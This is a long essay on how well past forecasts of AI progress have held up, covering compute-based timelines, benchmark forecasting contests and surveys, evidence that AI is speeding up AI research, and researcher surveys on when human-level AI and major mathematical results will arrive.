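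In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match this by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both arrived early. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 with a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that cost about $5 million, and a $499 games console passed it in 2020, though with less precise arithmetic, so the comparison is rough.

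Virginia Tech's 2003 machine did not produce human-level AI. Moravec's figure was for running a mind that someone had already worked out how to build, and learning takes far more calculation. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. The Virginia Tech machine would have needed about one and a half million years to do the same number.

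In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, reworked the method to use the compute needed to train a brain-like network. This gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that could transform the economy. Two years later, Cotra moved the date to 2040.

These forecasters did better than the founders and the many researchers who answered "never" in 2006, because they tracked the right quantity. But the early version of their method was poor at predicting when intelligence would arrive. It omitted the computation needed for learning, which biased its dates early, and it omitted better software and companies' willingness to spend far more on each system, which biased them late. Moravec's later forecast of robots that rival human intelligence by 2050 can't be judged yet.

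### New sources of improvement from 2024

Until 2024 most of the gains came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then began to get much more from the training that follows. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

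Such models also perform better when they use more compute to answer, by working through a problem at greater length or trying it several times. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer 89% of the time, and a test that recognizes right answers can then identify one. An agent, which is a model connected to tools, can also run the code it has written, read the error message and try again.

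Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. It also lists an explanation of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5: OpenAI had put more effort into training a smaller model after pretraining.

AI progress sped up in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, a 90% increase. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. The first reasoning models came out five months after the April date, so they cannot fully explain the speedup unless the estimated date is slightly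 off.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more strictly by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted the rest. For three of four measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

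The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, and several underestimated progress.

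### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may now be speeding up its own improvement. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Nearly all of that earlier period came after the 2024 speed-up, so the baseline was already fast.

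Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how much the answer depends on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, on its version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range across other ways to analyze the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
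| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Since the overall pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They have since moved their dates for advanced AI earlier.

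According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall AI progress. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labor and that compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

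The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the square root comes from a deliberately simple model and people judge their own speed poorly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Outsiders cannot check the main estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It is reasonable to conclude that AI is noticeably speeding up Anthropic's research, but the estimate of how much is much less reliable.

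### The walls that were supposed to stop it

People have predicted throughout this period that scaling was about to stop working. In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told *Wired* that bigger systems would not keep delivering progress. "At some point we're going to hit the wall," he said, adding that in many ways the field already had (quoted in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*). His main reason was cost, since the top experiments cost millions of dollars and he thought nobody could afford hundreds of millions.

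Kaplan's scaling laws appeared the next month, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model, later in 2020. Sam Altman, the company's head, has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Pesenti had correctly predicted that costs would grow quickly, but companies were willing to pay more than he expected.

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling laws were only observations, which might not hold forever, and that larger models had not become trustworthy. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that. On Epoch AI's index, the best OpenAI model scored about 119 in March 2022 and 126 a year later, although early scores are very uncertain. That was roughly the usual pace of improvement, with no sign of a wall, though Marcus's complaint about reliability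 has held up better.

The claim made in November 2024 had the most evidence behind it. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller advance than GPT-4, and Ilya Sutskever, by then running his own company, told Reuters that gains from scaling pretraining had leveled off. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4o, released the previous spring, had scored 128, but o1 had already reached 142 through reasoning. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. The reports were right that pretraining alone was yielding less, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole was badly wrong.

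A real slowdown could still come. *METR Time Horizons* considered one more likely than not in 2026 or 2027, while allowing that progress might speed up instead. Epoch AI points to a limit on the length of training runs. Developers have made their runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because newer chips and methods overtake them. On that trend, runs should reach nine months around 2027. Developers could then compensate by using more chips at once; otherwise, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

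## Benchmark forecasts scored against results

People who predicted that scaling would hit a wall rarely named a score or a date, so their predictions are hard to grade. Since 2019, several organizations have collected predictions that anyone can grade, usually of the best score an AI system will reach on a given benchmark by a given date.

The obvious way to grade a forecast is to compare its median with the result. If the forecaster gave a full range of probabilities, a grader can also check where the result falls within it. A result at the 95th percentile means the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to anything higher. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results that high or higher about one time in twenty.

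### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who led a machine learning research group at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

- MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high school students, who must work out the answer instead of choosing from a list. The best system scored 6.9%.
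- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. The best system scored about 44%, and guessing gives 25%.
- Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognize what people are doing with objects in short videos.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a program can still label small pictures after someone has altered them slightly to mislead it.

MATH seemed the furthest out of reach. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it, according to Planned Obsolescence, an AI blog by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would need new algorithms. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for models. Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected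 a score above 50% by 2025.

In June 2022, the Minerva model scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, where forecasters had expected 12.7%. The best MMLU score was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Video recognition slightly exceeded its forecast. Accuracy on altered pictures was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck, because Minerva's score came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they had expected roughly Minerva's score in 2025, so their forecast for that milestone would have been about three years too late either way.

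The Hypermind forecasters had also given almost no chance to scores as high as the actual ones on MATH and MMLU. This may be partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained his miss on MMLU, but he was fairly sure it did not explain his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without any such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026, but Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

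Nobody has found predictions for 2022 that AI researchers recorded in advance. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and his impression from conversations was that most colleagues expected even less. That is plausible, but it is only one person's impression.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and they were much better. The best MATH score was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, which fell at the 66th. The combined forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was about as good. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time but again gave the MMLU result almost no chance. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

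Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, since a forecast can be right by accident. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen, and on roughly the scale he expected, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also reported one roughly ten points higher, which did not count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. Had it counted, his forecasts would have been somewhat too low on both benchmarks.

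### The 2022 tournament

While Steinhardt was writing those forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute was running its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject specialists made predictions, debated them and then made final ones. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Four of the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 concerned AI test results: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

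AI systems reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For the results AI systems achieved on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, superforecasters had given chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The average across all four outcomes was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

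Some of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts may come from who had heard about Minerva. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about that time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round but stayed below the experts, whose median was 80%.

Both groups' spending forecasts were also far too low. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million, came out less than five months after the tournament ended.

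The same participants were too optimistic about two green technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both questions, as they were about AI. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from specialists' optimism about their own fields, which happened to be right in the case of AI.

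Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have missed all four AI results, so its success on other questions is no reason to use it for AI. Taking the median of all participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

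### Forecasts without a clear bias

The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI comes from Metaculus. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament there on 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each answer fell within the site's combined forecast. If the forecasts were unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with as many in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth. Taken together, the 69 answers were consistent with an even spread.

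The balance disappears when the questions are split by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that.

Prieto doubts that all these questions measured AI progress. One measure of computing power covered the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics processors. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The overall balance therefore comes from errors about benchmarks offsetting opposite errors about other things, and it doesn't show that the benchmark forecasts were sound.

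The forecasts were also not very accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far from the true value.

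A second exercise did produce accurate benchmark forecasts. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software repairs, Cybench has tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

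The median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench (1.1 against a result of 1.13) and FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%). It was 20 points too low on Cybench, about 13 too low on OSWorld and 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was plausible, since Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the many models it had tested, though no single model solved that many.

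The two closest forecasts, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, need some qualification. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted five of the seven problems, and rival models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% when the survey opened and jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so people who answered after that had a much easier question. Cotra answered a week before the announcement and later reviewed the results in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts were too low on FrontierMath and too high on nearly everything else, but still placed third in the survey.

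The respondents were not typical of AI experts. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Almost three-quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. This optimistic group's benchmark forecasts had little overall bias, which suggests that less optimistic groups would have forecast too low. Within the survey, though, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Even this optimistic group greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

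### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts, is the largest current source of benchmark forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes FrontierMath problems as the kind that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more.

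The best score on FrontierMath was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. By then, the best score had passed the experts' forecast for 2030, more than three years early. Todd, who is on the panel, had been more optimistic than most but had predicted only 32% for the end of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest section, which leaves little room to measure further progress with FrontierMath.

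In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Some panelists had expected this, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

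But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of that report pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right by luck about one time in twenty. The forecast was also for the best of the many models companies test, which makes a lucky score more likely. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which means eight right answers out of 15. A model that averages 14% would do that well less than one time in 2,000. The forecast was clearly too low, though a test this small can't show by how much.

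On April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the institute was still collecting answers, METR published its estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by December had already happened. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

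Cotra, by then at METR, also underestimated progress on time horizons at 50% success, which are longer because the model may fail half the time. In January 2026 the record was just under five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra predicted 24, with a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On March 5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast and guessed that the record would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

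The measured record had not reached 24 hours at that point, and the estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Cotra's change of mind was still reasonable, because if the true figure was near 12 hours, it would double to 24 by about September even on the old trend.

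Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been much more accurate than the other forecast, which was far too low, even though Cotra made both at the same time with much the same information. The best score was 154 in January, and Cotra expected 169 by the end of the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is roughly on track for Cotra's forecast.

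Cotra also predicted whether AI would manage ten tasks during 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, both on the easier list. On the harder list, it was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and whether it had written a publishable mathematics paper by itself was debatable. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra estimates that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. This estimate is rough. Two AI models helped with the grading, and Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

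ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability, compares the Brier scores of AI systems and superforecasters on the same questions. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017 points. AI had improved by 0.015 points in a year, so the trend pointed to a tie in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

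*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the published summary left out much of what they had said. By July 2026 AI had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The date projected from the trend was therefore about four months too late. The superforecasters' date could still prove right, because it was for AI beating them rather than matching them.

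### Which groups erred, and by how much

The table gives medians unless otherwise noted. "Open" means the deadline has not passed and the result so far does not settle the question.

| Forecasters | What they predicted | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
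| Hypermind, 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | Slightly higher | Slightly too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slightly too high |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Result at 41st percentile | 69.6% | About right |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | Result at 66th percentile | 86.4% | About right |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Four AI results by mid-2025 | 9.7% average chance | All four happened | Far too low |
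| Experts, 2022 | The same four results | 24.6% average chance | All four happened | Too low |
| Metaculus tournament | 69 questions resolved by June 2023 | Varied | Varied | Too low on benchmarks, no bias overall |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
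| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Panel experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| Panel public, 2025 | FrontierMath, 2030 | 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
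| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open, probably too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon at 50% success, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February | Open, probably too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 166 in September | Open, close |
| Panel superforecasters, early 2026 | AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 | About level in July 2026 | Open |

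Forecast errors are easier to compare across benchmarks in time than in percentage points, because a test near its ceiling leaves little room for a miss. The Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of 50% after almost four years, but models reached it in less than one. The panel's experts expected 75% on FrontierMath after about five years, but models reached it in little more than one. The misses in the AI Digest survey were much smaller.

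Superforecasters did worst on the AI questions of the 2022 tournament. Todd says that they and the public also underestimated AI the most over the past 18 months, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's forecasts only partly support grouping superforecasters with the public. In 2025 its superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, expected slightly less AI progress than the experts. But by spring 2026 they forecast slightly longer time horizons than the experts did, and the public forecast the shortest.

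The public's forecasts for FrontierMath were also much lower than the experts'. The most accurate forecasts came from people who followed AI benchmarks closely, such as Steinhardt in 2022 and the AI Digest respondents. These groups were small or self-selected, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that they would do best.

The verdicts from 2026 deserve less weight than the earlier ones. In October 2026, a grader could already show that a forecast for 2030 was too low because the score had passed it, but nobody could show that such a forecast was too high until the deadline. Early grading therefore finds underestimates first. Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because only the forecasts that were too early could fail. The exercises that ended on fixed dates in 2022, 2023 and 2025 don't have the early-grading bias, and most of their benchmark errors were also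 underestimates.

### How many separate surprises?

The table contains 17 settled AI results from named tests, counting the tournament's four questions separately. They provide far fewer than 17 independent pieces of evidence, because one strong model can raise scores on many tests at once. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together. MATH and MMLU also appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and the panel.

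A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts have errors that all correlate with one another by *r*, their average is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. With *n* = 17 and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is about four. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. Nobody has measured the real correlation across these exercises, so both numbers are illustrations.

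The tournament shows how much a comparison between groups depends on whether the results are independent. If its four AI results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. The results would then favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If the results were as closely tied as possible, all four would happen whenever the least likely one did. The chance of all four would then be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the results would favor the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these, so the four questions don't support a strong conclusion about superforecasters.

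The underestimates occurred in different years, however, and for partly different reasons. Minerva surprised forecasters in 2022, before GPT-4 existed. The Olympiad gold came after developers had begun training models to reason, and FrontierMath scores more than doubled again in 2026. These can reasonably be counted as three or four partly separate surprises. They show that most groups' benchmark forecasts were too low in this period, but they are too few to predict how many months off the next forecast will be.

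Several more forecasts come due on December 31, 2026, including those for time horizons and the Epoch index. The time horizon forecasts may be impossible to score precisely. Cotra warned in March that by the end of the year METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the best models.

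## Predicted dates for human-level AI and other milestones

Most benchmark forecasts can be checked within a few years, but a forecast of human-level AI can take decades to resolve. Until then, a grader can examine how people arrived at their dates and whether nearer milestones came when the same people expected them.

### How the researcher surveys work

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, has led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' method, the paper on the first survey was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

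*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the surveys of 2022 and 2023. The team invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal during the previous year. In 2022, they invited researchers from two venues and 738 answered. In 2023, they expanded to six venues and 2,778 answered.

The HLMI question is about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Half of them give the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

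The analysts turn each person's three answers into a smooth curve with a probability for every year, then average the curves. The published date is the year when the average reaches 50%. A typical respondent might give quite a different date, as this invented example with five respondents shows:

| Deadline | Chance given by each respondent | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 20% | 5% |
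| 2100 | 100%, 100%, 95%, 10%, 5% | 62% | 95% |

One confident person pulls the average up for 2040, and two doubters pull it down for 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found this pattern throughout the 2023 answers and used the median instead, though with very low confidence that this was an improvement. The choice of curve fitted to each person's answers matters much less than the choice between average and median. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%, yet better-fitting curves barely changed the combined result.

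A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of the researchers had responded, and that those who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. But that comparison can't show whether people who answered had different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't.

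### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The surveys use two questions about human-level AI. Some respondents get the HLMI question, which is about every task. Others predict when full automation of labor will arrive, meaning that machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
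| All occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates in the second row should therefore be little or no later than those in the first, but they were 69 years later in 2023 and 104 years later in 2022. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expected people to have AI that was better at everything and then leave it unused for generations.

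In the paper's first version, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offer several possible explanations. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or predicted adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

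A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities expected HLMI in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years expected it in 34. In the raw answers in Adamczewski, the typical respondent asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI said 20 years from then, but the typical respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

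Changing a question's wording can move the predicted date by 17 or 69 years, while everything that happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including the release of ChatGPT, moved it by 13. The answers are therefore poor evidence about whether researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s or in the next century. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative, and both dates did move earlier between 2022 and 2023. But the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

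People who quote a single date usually choose the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result had received far more coverage than the result for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists 2047 among its key findings and mentions full automation under the limitations of surveys. When Adamczewski combined the two questions, the median researcher gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of researchers gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048.

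The 2023 respondents also estimated how far their own areas of AI had come toward human level since they started working in them. If each area continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Robin Hanson's informal survey had implied that this would take centuries, and the researchers he asked had seen no acceleration. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said the first half. But the typical respondent had worked in their area for just five years, so the projection is based on a short and unusually fast period.

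### Mathematics

Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000, with $1 million for solving each, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers answered, and their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd. That was slightly later than in the previous survey, although OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in 2024.

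In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

In September 2026, the month the 2024 survey appeared, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and another of the seven Millennium problems. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*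 (2026).

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer checks. These also confirmed a 76,000-line version and a more general result.

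These successes were part of a broader jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure a problem's fame better than its difficulty, but a jump this large would show up under any plausible ranking.

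Djbinder also tested the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than building a theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the data don't support that idea.

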